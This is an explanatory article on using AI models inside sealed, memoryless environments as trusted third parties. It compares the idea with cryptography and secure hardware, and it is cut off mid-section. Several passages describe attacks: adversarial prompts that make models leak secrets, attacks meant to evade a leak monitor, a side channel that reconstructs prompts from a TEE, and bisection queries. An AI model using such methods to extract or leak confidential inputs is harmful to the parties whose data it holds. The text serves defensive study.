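# Trusted Capable Model Environments: Using AI Models as Trusted Third Parties

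## What the proposal is and how it differs from cryptography and secure hardware

A trusted third party is trusted to take private data from people who distrust each other, compute an agreed result and reveal nothing else. A trusted capable model environment (TCME) would give that job to an AI model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025), by seven researchers at Google or Google DeepMind, suggests running a capable model in a sealed environment that keeps no memory of what passes through it and limits both what goes in and what comes out. The proposal is meant for questions about prose, pictures or program code, which existing tools for private computation handle badly. Those tools handle other questions very well, so the case for a TCME depends on their limits.

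### Finding out who is richer

Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth. Andrew Yao posed this problem in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) as a special case of a more general one, in which m people each hold a private number and want to know the value of some function f(x1, ..., xm) of all the numbers.

The traditional solution is for Alice and Bob each to tell their figure privately to a friend they both trust, who then announces the winner. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier uses this example in his March 2025 blog post *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*. A trusted friend can handle any question they understand, but they learn both figures, and Alice and Bob have to rely on their honesty and discretion for as long as the figures matter.

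Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that replace the friend. They let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In Yao's own solution, Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Bob picks a large random number x, encrypts it with Alice's public key to get k, and sends her k − j + 1. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The j-th of these is k, so it decrypts to x, but Alice can't tell which result is x because all ten look equally random to her. She chooses a random prime p such that dividing the results by p leaves remainders at least 2 apart, and keeps those remainders. She leaves the first i remainders unchanged, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list and p. Bob looks only at the j-th entry. If it equals the remainder of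 x divided by p, Alice added nothing to it, so i is at least j. Otherwise, Bob is richer. Bob then tells Alice the result.

Alice and Bob are trusting a mathematical assumption here, that nobody can undo the encryption without the key. Protocols with more participants often need a second assumption, that certain of them do not collude. Yao's protocol is impractical for large ranges because its list has one entry for every possible fortune. He also proved a more general result. If a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and similar gates) of size C computes a yes-or-no function, two parties can compute that function privately by exchanging a number of bits proportional to C, at any fixed level of security. Much of the overhead of MPC still depends on circuit size.

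People do accept the overhead of multi-party computation for well-defined questions. *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography (Block, 2026), describes a Danish sugar-beet auction of 2009, widely regarded as the first real deployment, and an Estonian study of 2015. The Estonian government wanted to know whether IT students were dropping out because companies hired them too early, but privacy law kept it from looking at the education and tax records. The study used a three-party computation to analyze the records instead, and found no correlation between working and failing to graduate.

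A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) has a narrower use. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier has to trust that the proof system is sound, meaning that a dishonest prover cannot prove a false statement, and the prover has to trust that it leaks nothing. As Block points out, a ZKP protects only the prover's data, so it cannot solve the millionaires' problem by itself. Alice could prove that she is richer than Bob, but Bob would first have to tell her how much he has. ZKPs more often serve as components of MPC protocols.

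The hardware solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Alice and Bob would each send an encrypted figure to a short comparison program running inside it. Attestation is meant to let them verify that only this program will receive the figures. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write an attestation as σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce). The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code, combines it with a nonce (a fresh random number chosen by the verifier), and signs both with a key that the hardware protects. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.

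Alice and Bob are then trusting the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, whose certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip. They are also trusting that no side channel, an unintended signal such as running time or power use, reveals the figures. Finally, they are trusting the program, so somebody has to read its code. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of code that sends all its data to another server. The attestation is valid and no encryption has failed, but the data is no longer confidential.

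None of the methods described so far stops participants from lying about their inputs. Yao observed that no protocol can prevent Alice from behaving as if she had a different fortune, and she could also give a false number to a friend or an AI system.

### The proposal

Every one of these techniques except the friend needs someone to write the question down exactly, as a circuit or a program. That is quick for "is A bigger than B", but Duddu and He describe a case where it doesn't work. Two parties hold confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts, one containing "customer making sub-$10k deposits" and the other "account splitting deposits below threshold". A fraud investigator would see the same trick in both. Private set intersection, the kind of MPC that finds the elements two secret lists share, finds no match because the two strings are different.

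Shumailov and colleagues start from the same problem as secure multi-party computation (MPC). Parties P1, ..., Pn hold private data x1, ..., xn and want to compute y = F(x1, ..., xn) for an agreed function F. The result must be correct, meaning that y equals the value of F on those inputs, and private, meaning that nobody learns anything about an honest party's data beyond what y reveals. The proposal adds a machine learning model M that can compute F accurately and efficiently enough for the users to accept. Each party sends its data to the environment, M computes y, and the environment releases it. The parties exchange no messages with each other.

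The parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, and constraints on the input and output. For the millionaires, *Trusted Capable Model Environments* suggests Gemma, Google's family of open models, and the prompt `Say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise? A={} and B={}.` The inputs must be 32-bit integers, and the only approved outputs are "first" and "second".

Suppose A is 7,000,000 and B is 4,000,000. The environment checks that both are integers, which keeps out any text that the model might treat as an instruction, then inserts them into the prompt and runs the model. If the model outputs "first", the environment releases it, but if the model outputs a sentence that mentions 4,000,000, the filter blocks it. An observer of a single run therefore sees one of two words or nothing, whatever the model produces. The prompt is the whole specification, and under it two equal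 fortunes yield "second". If Alice's figure stayed in place across runs, Bob could find it in about 32 runs by entering one value after another. A model without memory cannot detect this, so something outside the model has to count the runs.

The proposal lists three properties that make such an arrangement worth trusting. The first is statelessness, which means the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so no private data remains to leak later and earlier dealings with a user cannot affect how the model treats them. The second is explicit information flow control, which means fixed rules on what data may enter, move within and leave the environment. This includes verifiability, since users need a way to check that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it can do the task and behaves as the parties expect.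 The 2025 paper describes all of this as only partly achievable at the time.

"Trusted Capable Model Environments" uses a hypothetical box to show what fully achieving its proposal might look like. The box contains a chip that implements one open model in hardware. The parties compare radiographs of the chip with the blueprints to confirm which model it is. Its memory is volatile and can be erased by a hardware procedure, and the parties can cut the power at any time to reset it. A metal enclosure called a Faraday cage blocks radio signals that could leak information. The output circuit can return only a number from 1 to 10. A model in such a box could read anyone's secrets but would have almost no way to pass them on.

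Nobody is likely to build the box soon. Gloria Z says chips with the model's weights built into the metal are possible in theory, but they would need custom manufacturing and would lock the owner into one model while the industry keeps releasing new ones. In practice, Shumailov and colleagues rely instead on trusted execution environments (TEEs), with separate enclaves to enforce the output constraints, and on a neutral host that all participants accept.

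Trusted Capable Model Environments assumes that the environment is secure and isolated, that the information flow control mechanism works and resists tampering, and that someone has vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors before use. If all of this holds, privacy follows, even against whoever operates the machine, but a sceptic would want evidence for these assumptions. Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, thought the paper "probably not sound" after a few pages because it assumes so much. That is too harsh for a paper that sets out a research programme, but it is a fair warning against reading the threat model as a security result.

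The intended uses are more persuasive than the millionaires' problem. Research groups often discover too late that they have been working on the same problem. Each group would submit its list of current projects as plain text, and the environment would return a single Boolean indicating whether they are competing. The groups describe their work in different formats and at different levels of abstraction, so a circuit would have nothing obvious to compare. In another case, a model reviews a day's camera recordings from a rented business property and outputs YES only if the space is severely damaged, so the landlord never watches the tenant. Another proposed use is a regulator's audit of a firm's confidential systems.

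### Where each technique is cheaper

The authors set the TCME against MPC and ZKPs in one table and against TEEs in another. The table below combines the two.

| | Purpose | What one has to trust | Cost and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCME | Imprecisely defined or unstructured tasks over private data | The model's capability and trustworthiness, information flow control, statelessness | One run of the model; communication in proportion to input size, in a single round |
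| MPC | Joint computation of a function over data that several parties hold | Mathematical assumptions, non-collusion between parties, or both | Circuit size and depth; communication can grow more slowly than the input |
| ZKP | One prover convinces verifiers without revealing the input | Soundness and zero knowledge | Circuit size and depth; proofs can have constant size and need no interaction |
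| TEE | Secure execution of arbitrary code | The code and the isolated environment | Enclave size, code verification and performance set the limits |

TCMEs and TEEs differ less than their two separate rows suggest. If a TCME runs inside a TEE, which is the paper's expected setup, it inherits the TEE's trust assumptions and its limits on size and speed. *Trusted Capable Model Environments* argues that a TCME needs only part of that trust, because the hardware has to guarantee one specific model with a fixed prompt and fixed constraints, whereas a general TEE must handle arbitrary code. The TEE is probably best understood as one way to build the protected environment, and the TCME as a plan for what to run inside it.

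"Trusted Capable Model Environments" illustrates the boundary with MPC with a worked example. Two companies want to know how much their customers overlap in age without revealing which ages each targets. With five age ranges, a company that targets the youngest two writes [1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. If the other company's vector is [0, 1, 1, 0, 0], an AND gate at each position gives [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], and adding the entries gives an overlap of one age range.

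The usual way to do this privately is a garbled circuit, a two-party technique that also goes back to Yao. One company encrypts the truth table of every gate, along with its own input, and sends them to the other company. The second company needs keys that match its own vector, and gets them by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver picks one of two keys and the sender does not learn which. The second company then evaluates the circuit gate by gate without seeing any intermediate value, and the first company supplies the key that decrypts the final count. The amount of work grows linearly with the size of the circuit and the inputs. In the TCME version, the companies would give Gemma two lists of ages and prompt it to return the overlap as a number.

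"Trusted Capable Model Environments" acknowledges that a garbled circuit is likely more efficient than a model for five age ranges. It expects the balance to shift as the companies use finer age bands or add other sensitive attributes, since the circuit grows while the resources needed for a model run stay roughly constant. The example does not fully support that argument. Five age ranges, twenty regions and ten income bands make a thousand combinations, which require a thousand AND gates and an adder. That is still a small circuit, and a model would have to process the longer lists too. Garbled circuits stop being useful when the kind of data changes. If each company described its customers in a paragraph of marketing prose, no one could specify what the gates should compare. The example's output constraint is also too loose. It permits any floating-point number, which could encode the other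 company's entire vector, when a count from 0 to 5 would be enough.

Running a whole language model under cryptographic protection is a more serious alternative than a hand-written circuit, because the parties could have open-ended questions answered with mathematical secrecy. This is possible because a language model is itself a very large calculation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that attempt it. Since 2024, the largest model run under conventional protection has had 13 billion parameters, while public models have passed a trillion. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the paper projects that each token (the fragment of text a model produces in one step) would take between two minutes and several hours, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. The two-minute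 figure excludes the time needed to deliver about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take another 20 minutes over a fast local network.

These projections support the 2025 paper's use of "infeasible" for any task that requires the model to reason at length before answering. The word is a little strong for tasks that need only a YES or NO, which is a single token. Two companies considering a merger might well wait an hour for that answer, if a fairly small model could make the judgement and the documents were short.

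The computation needed for proofs has fallen faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that uses one graphics processor to prove that a 32-billion-parameter model produced a given text from a given prompt. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but the paper also describes FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic that produces zero-knowledge proofs and handles a 400-billion-parameter model. The ZKP entry in the 2025 comparison is therefore out of date on computational requirements. A proof of this kind still does not replace a TCME, because whoever runs the model to make the proof sees everyone's inputs.

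### What the authors concede, and what critics said

A cryptographic protocol comes with a definition of security and a proof that relies on a well-studied mathematical problem being hard to solve. Shumailov and colleagues say that a TCME has nothing equivalent and that its guarantees are heuristic. Better engineering can narrow this gap but not close it. Proving that a system computes a function correctly requires an exact definition of the function, and there may be none for a question like "which of these plans is riskier?", on which two competent analysts can disagree without either making an error. Even with an exact function, Shumailov and colleagues' test on graph colouring went badly. Where possible, they suggest having the model turn a vague request into a circuit or a program, which MPC or a separate enclave then runs.

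They also anticipate the objection that a TCME merely replaces one trusted party with another. They agree that it does, but say the trust is of a different kind. Trusting a human intermediary means relying on a person's choice to be honest and keep quiet, while trusting a TCME means relying on the model's design, the information flow rules and the absence of memory to limit what it could store or reveal. This reply works well for secrecy but less well for correctness, since no output filter can detect when an answer of "first" is wrong. Users must also still trust the chip maker and whoever vetted the model. A reader called lurker raised this under Schneier's post, asking how anyone would know that the data had really been deleted and pointing out that finance has crooked auditors.

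Schneier himself was more taken with the idea. He had written about human third parties in a 1993 textbook, and saw two advantages in a machine: people can audit its processing, and they can delete it when the work is done. His examples include judging which of two business plans is the riskier investment and which of two unpublished novels has more sex scenes. Both tasks are beyond what cryptography can do. Alice and Bob could each test the model in their own laboratory until they were satisfied that it was fair, which no human mediator would tolerate. Schneier nevertheless called the idea "still mostly science fiction".

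The first reader to reply, Cigaes, objected that Alice and Bob could instead agree on a programming language and a trivial program that asks for both incomes, prints the comparison and forgets them. The objection is correct for incomes, and the paper itself calls the millionaires' problem an unlikely application for a TCME. It does not apply to the business plans, because nobody can write an equivalent program for them.

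A broader version appeared in April 2025 in a blog post, *Artificial Intelligences as Trusted Third Parties (AI as TTPs)* (2025), which describes a TCME as "indistinguishable from any other trusted program". This seems right for the protections around the program, since isolation, access rules, encryption and erasure work the same way for a language model as for a spreadsheet. But a model is harder to check. Alice can read a ten-line comparison program and know what it will do with every possible input, whereas she can only test a model on some inputs. The flexibility that lets a model judge a business plan also prevents her from checking it by reading it. Duddu and He found no concrete details for building a TCME in the 2025 paper, but they had a related system working by September 2026.

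## Whether the environment can keep the inputs secret

Private data can leak from a TCME through the model's answer, side channels, or memory that survives the run. Restricting what the model may answer doesn't prevent leaks through side channels or leftover memory, which depend on the hardware and how its operators run it.

### Answers of one bit

An answer that can only be YES or NO carries at most one bit of information, regardless of what the model has read or how badly it behaves. If the environment sometimes blocks an answer, silence becomes a third possible outcome, which raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Releasing NO whenever the filter blocks an answer would restore the one-bit limit but make the answers somewhat less accurate.

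Even a single bit of output may reveal everything worth knowing. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on selling inventions, gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Rival programmes could have avoided many dead ends if they had known only that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked. So the parties have to decide whether they are willing to reveal the agreed answer, as well as how to stop anything else from getting out.

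Shumailov and colleagues propose using the environment to keep research groups from duplicating each other's work. If two groups each submit twenty projects and the answer is YES, neither learns which project overlaps. But if one group submits a single project, a YES tells it that its rival is working on the same thing. The group could also submit projects it has made up. Suppose the rival has one secret project, and it is on a list of 1,024 plausible topics. A dishonest group could submit half the list, then half of whichever part contains the match, and keep halving until it finds the topic in ten runs.

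The landlord's camera is safer because the landlord cannot change the prompt or choose the recording. Each daily check reveals at most one bit about that day, and later checks reveal nothing more about it. Someone who had tampered with the model could make it answer YES when a certain visitor appeared, but the tenant also receives every YES and would notice a false report of damage.

### Repeated queries

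The danger is greatest when one party can vary their own input while the other's stays the same. Shumailov and colleagues do not work through this case, but suppose Bob wants to find Alice's fortune, which is one of about 4.3 billion possible integers. He enters the midpoint, 2,147,483,647, and learns which half contains her fortune. He then enters the midpoint of that half, and so on. If Alice has 7,000,000, the first nine answers are all "second", which puts her below 8,388,608. The tenth is "first", which puts her above 4,194,303. The full search takes 32 runs, but twelve are enough to narrow her fortune to a range of about a million.

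MPC has the same weakness. A perfectly secure protocol for this comparison would give Bob the same 32 answers, because MPC protects everything except the output. But Alice has to take part in every run of an MPC protocol, so she can count the runs and refuse to continue. If a TCME keeps her figure on file, she may never find out that Bob is asking. A TCME needs a counter outside the model, and the operator must not be able to reset it.

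Google has built a counter of this kind to learn what people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones for, without anyone at Google reading their transcripts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works. Phones whose owners have opted in encrypt some transcripts and upload them to a TEE, where the model Gemma 3 4B sorts them by topic. A program then counts the transcripts in each topic and adds random noise to the totals before releasing them.

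*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a key service, also in a TEE, that gives decryption keys only to approved programs and keeps a protected record of which data they have used. The paper's sample policy allows one use per upload. The service holds the record and the keys in the same memory, so an operator who wiped the record to get another query would also destroy the keys.

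Daniel Ramage and Peter Kairouz worked on both this system and the TCME proposal, but this system protects its output differently. Developers may change the prompt as often as they like, because the noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one contribution can affect the published result. Google's example uses ε = 1, which means adding or removing one contribution changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance for failure. Lagzdin and Ramage call this a guarantee for each user. Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate contribution, so the figure holds for a person only if their phone uploads once in the relevant period.

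Adding noise works for totals over many people. But if Alice and Bob want a verdict on only two business plans, the noise needed to protect either plan would make the verdict useless.

### Answers in free text

Many questions need more than a YES or NO. The trusted model environment (TME) that Duddu and He built allows 48 tokens per answer. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, an answer can hold almost 800 bits, enough for several names and a phone number. A list of permitted outputs doesn't help, because a leak and a proper answer are both ordinary prose. The check has to consider what the answer means, and TME uses another model for this.

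Duddu and He ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a TEE that combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. They tested three applications: answering questions about one party's private document, finding the categories that several parties' private sets share, and answering questions from a private database.

They first hardened each model by latent adversarial training. This nudges the model's internal activations in the direction that makes it most likely to print a secret, then trains the model to withhold the secret anyway. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour helps preserve its other abilities. When the system is in use, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, checks each answer for leaks, including paraphrased ones. If it flags a leak, it rewrites the answer to remove the secret.

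The table gives the results for gemma-2-9b on questions about a private document. Leakage is the share of answers that disclose a sensitive item. The adversarial queries came from two established methods for making models misbehave, and the indirect ones were requests to describe or spell out an item. Answer quality measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

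| | Unprotected model | After adversarial training | With monitor and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage, adversarial queries | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Verbatim leakage, indirect queries | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Leakage including paraphrases, indirect queries | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Answer quality | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.804 |

Running an ordinary model in a TEE is clearly not enough, since the unprotected model leaked a secret every time it was attacked. The rise from 0.22 to 0.33 is less certain than it looks, because results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 0.27). In the database application, however, adversarial training clearly made gemma-2-9b worse, raising verbatim leakage under indirect queries from 0.61 to 0.89. The training is therefore not a safeguard by itself, though the monitor and rewriting then brought leakage down to 0.05.

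The protection lowers quality slightly on document questions and more on other tasks. Gemma-2-9b's accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense tests fell from 72.0% to 67.6%, and its score for finding shared categories fell from 0.778 to 0.638.

The true leakage is probably higher than these figures. Duddu and He counted only items that an automatic detector, Microsoft Presidio, had marked as sensitive, so they call their rates a lower bound. The detector looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so a diagnosis or a trade secret would not have counted. Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answer was itself a sensitive item, which left out the cases where answering correctly would reveal the secret.

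Paraphrased leaks are a particular worry because the judge that counted them was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so a paraphrase that gets past the monitor could well get past the judge too. Even by the test's count, the monitor caught 98% of gemma-2-9b's leaks on document questions but only 75% of OLMo-2-7B's in the shared-categories application. Duddu and He did try attacks designed to evade the monitor as well as the model, and found them ineffective after adversarial training.

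TME is fast enough for practical use. An answer takes 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, the monitor's check 8.6 seconds and a rewrite 29.4 seconds. An answer from gemma-2-9b therefore takes about 12 seconds if it passes the check and about 41 if it has to be rewritten. Duddu and He cite about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model under MPC, so a 20-token answer would take about 100 minutes.

### Side channels

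A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so anyone who can time it can estimate the answer's length. If the answer is a list of what two parties have in common, the length suggests how much they share. TME prevents this by making the model generate the same number of tokens every time, with padding after the real answer. As Duddu and He describe it, the padding covers only the answering model. When the monitor flags an answer, rewriting it adds about half a minute, so an observer who timed the whole process could probably tell.

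The choice of which database records to read can reveal the query. TME therefore reads every record in a fixed order for each query and takes notes on anything relevant. This cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 0.63 to 0.05. But gemma-2-9b needs 3.2 seconds per record, so scanning 100,000 records would take almost four days. Several parties can share one scan, though Duddu and He still consider scanning larger databases prohibitive.

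They leave attacks on the TEE hardware out of scope and assume that suitable defences are in place. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *SparSEEty* how much depends on that assumption. They attacked a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, the same kind of TEE that TME uses for its processor. The model ran on software that saves time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons, so the weights it fetched depended on the text.

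The attacker in this experiment controls the host machine but cannot read the protected memory. The attacker blocks access to the memory pages that hold the weights of certain neurons. Whenever the model needs one of those pages, the processor reports a fault to the host, which shows that the corresponding neuron was active. The attacker then runs a separate copy of the model and tries likely words until one produces the same pattern of activity. By monitoring 100 neurons, the attacker reconstructed both prompts and responses almost completely, with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

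An output constraint would not have helped, because this attacker reads the input directly and the one-bit limit applies only to people who see nothing except the answer. The attack does not carry over directly to TME, which runs its models on a graphics processor, and operators can avoid it by giving up the time-saving software. But it used a common optimisation and a documented feature of the hardware, so other optimisations may well have similar problems. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems.

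### What stays in memory

Erasing the text of a conversation may not erase what the model has retained from it. Some recent models compress all the text they have processed into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, and each new token changes the whole block. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) could still infer private facts from a small, noisy sample of this state after the conversation had moved on to public matters. In another experiment, they used an ordinary account on a shared graphics processor to infer a person's age from the whole device's power use while the model was handling only public requests.

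The power attack needed repeated requests and careful calibration, and the private data was constructed or synthetic. Fu and colleagues also studied services that deliberately keep the state to remember their users. If a TCME erased its state after each run, nothing would be left to recover through such an attack, but operators would have to erase the numerical state as well as the text.

Google's system resets the model's internal state in software after each upload. Graphics processors are harder to clear. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the H100 and H200 had no way to guarantee that no data remained from earlier use, so operators would have to isolate them and switch the power off and on. Restarting between users would be slow, since TME takes about a minute at start-up just to compute its model's fingerprint. Duddu and He measured leakage through answers and record access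 but did not test what remained on the graphics processor afterwards.

### Bargaining over a secret

Reliable deletion would also make it easier to sell an idea. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer won't pay for information without inspecting it, but has no need to pay after inspecting it. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with an investor's backing and $400,000 to the inventor alone. If the inventor explains it, the investor can use it for free, so the inventor says nothing and both miss out on a share of the extra $600,000.

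Stephenson and colleagues propose an NDAI agreement, named after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a TEE, and the investor gives its agent a spending limit. The inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. The investor can't get the idea without paying for it, so the inventor's best strategy is now to disclose everything instead of staying silent. If the agents split the gain equally, the price is $700,000 and each side is $300,000 better off.

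*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats this as a case of committing to forget, which human negotiators cannot do. In its model, the other players can see that a player has chosen to forget, because otherwise they would have no reason to act differently.

A failed negotiation still reveals that the agents could not agree. An investor could send in agents with different spending limits to find out what the invention is worth, much as Bob did with Alice's fortune. But the investor would have to buy the invention as soon as one agent reached a deal.

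The inventor's safety also depends on the secret's value, since a valuable enough secret would make breaking into the TEE worthwhile. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that several would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a 50% chance of detection and the penalty is $1 million, then by their formula one provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $1 million, and three with a secret worth up to $21 million. These figures assume that the chances of detection are independent, and nobody has good estimates of the real chances. The agents also need the whole secret in one place to discuss it, unless they run under MPC.

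The agents themselves may not cooperate. When Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park had language models play the board game *Diplomacy* with and without NDAI-style negotiations, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances with them. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) then directly tested how models respond to evidence that they are in a TEE. Ten models each tried to sell ten inventions under four conditions, with five repeats, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1.

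Average disclosure was 0.303 when the prompt said there was no TEE and 0.445 when it said there was one. Adding an attestation that passed raised the average only to 0.468, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.569 to 0.163. An attestation that failed cut the average to 0.091, and all ten models disclosed less.

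The attestations were simulated and no model ran in a TEE, but this matters little because a model sees only the text it receives either way. Disclosure may not measure trust, since a model may hold back details as a bargaining tactic. Still, a claim without evidence raised average disclosure about six times as much as the passing attestation did, and a dishonest host can easily make that claim. The inventor would be safer verifying the attestation with ordinary software before giving the agent the secret, and then instructing the agent to disclose it in full.

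## Checking which model ran and whether its answer is right

Someone who receives an answer from a TCME wants to know that the agreed model produced it from the agreed inputs, and that it is correct. Hardware signatures and cryptographic proofs can show that the agreed model and inputs were used, but not that the answer is correct, because they are just as valid when it is wrong.

### Signing each step

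TME, the system Duddu and He built, produces a chain of signed statements. Suppose Alice has a medical note and Bob asks whether the symptoms it describes are consistent with angina.

1. At start-up, TME hashes the model's weights, including the small set of extra weights added by adversarial training, and signs the result: σ_M = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce).
2. When Alice's note arrives, TME signs a hash of it: σ_in = Sign(Hash(input), nonce). It hashes the copy in protected memory, so the operator can't swap the note afterwards.
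3. Once the model has answered, TME signs a hash that ties the prompt π, the input, the model and the output together: σ_inf = Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce).
4. TME also signs the monitor's verdict and any rewritten answer, and links each to σ_inf.

Bob checks that the signatures trace back to certificates from Intel and Nvidia and that the nonce is the one he issued. He then recomputes the hashes of everything he can see, such as his own question and the answer. He can't see Alice's note, so she has to publish its hash beforehand for him to compare.

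A plain hash doesn't hide a short input. If Alice's input were her fortune, one of about 4.3 billion integers, Bob could hash every possible value on an ordinary computer until one matched. Alice can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to her input before hashing. Duddu and He mention salts for the case where one signature covers several parties' results.

The signatures cost very little. Even when the hardware signs every statement, they add less than 0.2% to the running time.

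As with any TEE, Bob still has to trust the chip makers, the published code, and the host's physical security. The host has the chip in its building, and anyone who extracted a signing key from a genuine chip could sign statements about code that never ran on it. If a bug in the code let someone change the answer before step 3, every signature would still be valid.

### Private inference in practice

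Several companies already run models in TEEs and let customers verify the code before sending a prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews how this has worked. Most of the failures it describes come from the code and its settings.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. After his findings came out in November 2026, the routing service OpenRouter removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company also removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero data retention, some only as a precaution. According to Miller, one of the three providers was apparently Phala, which serves models only from TEEs. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker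 also needed to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

Another provider, NEAR AI, was attacked even though its TEE was working properly. NEAR AI served its models with SGLang, an open-source program with a function for updating a model's weights. That function can execute incoming data as code, so it needs an administrator's password, which NEAR AI had never set. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach an administrator function and run malicious code. Customers couldn't have detected the problem from an attestation, because the vulnerable software was the software they expected.

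Outside reviewers had come close to preventing this. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version since July and noted the missing password in August, but missed both flaws the attacker used. In another case, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in the reseller Venice's encryption that would let an insider read customers' answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of any of this software.

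A TCME could avoid some of these problems. Its parties agree on a fixed model, so it doesn't need a function that changes the weights, and it needs far fewer features than a commercial service. But someone competent still has to read the code, and publishing it doesn't guarantee that they will find the flaws in time.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show which model ran without relying on a chip maker's signature. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint, and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. A routing service that substituted a cheaper model couldn't produce a valid proof.

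*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. A single H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. So if an answer costs one cent, proving it costs between 70 cents and a dollar.

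*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

These costs make both the 2025 comparison and a later assessment out of date. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. A chatbot company probably won't pay 70 times as much for every reply, but a regulator who needs to be sure of one answer could easily afford it.

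FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic describes it as intermediate progress. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A TCME would also need a different version of FlashProve, which is meant for a customer who knows the prompt but not the weights. In a TCME, everyone may know the weights, but Bob mustn't see Alice's part of the prompt, so the proof would have to hide her part instead of the weights. The prover would have to run in a TEE to keep the inputs secret. This combination would be stronger than a TEE alone, because an attacker who broke into the TEE could steal the inputs but couldn't pass off another model's answer as the agreed model's.

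### The graph-colouring test

None of this makes the model's answer correct. The only experiment in the 2025 paper tested correctness on graph 3-colouring, a classic problem from cryptography. A 3-colouring gives each node of a graph one of three colours so that no two connected nodes share a colour. A ZKP can show that someone knows a valid colouring. In the TCME version, that person gives the colouring to a model, which answers YES or NO.

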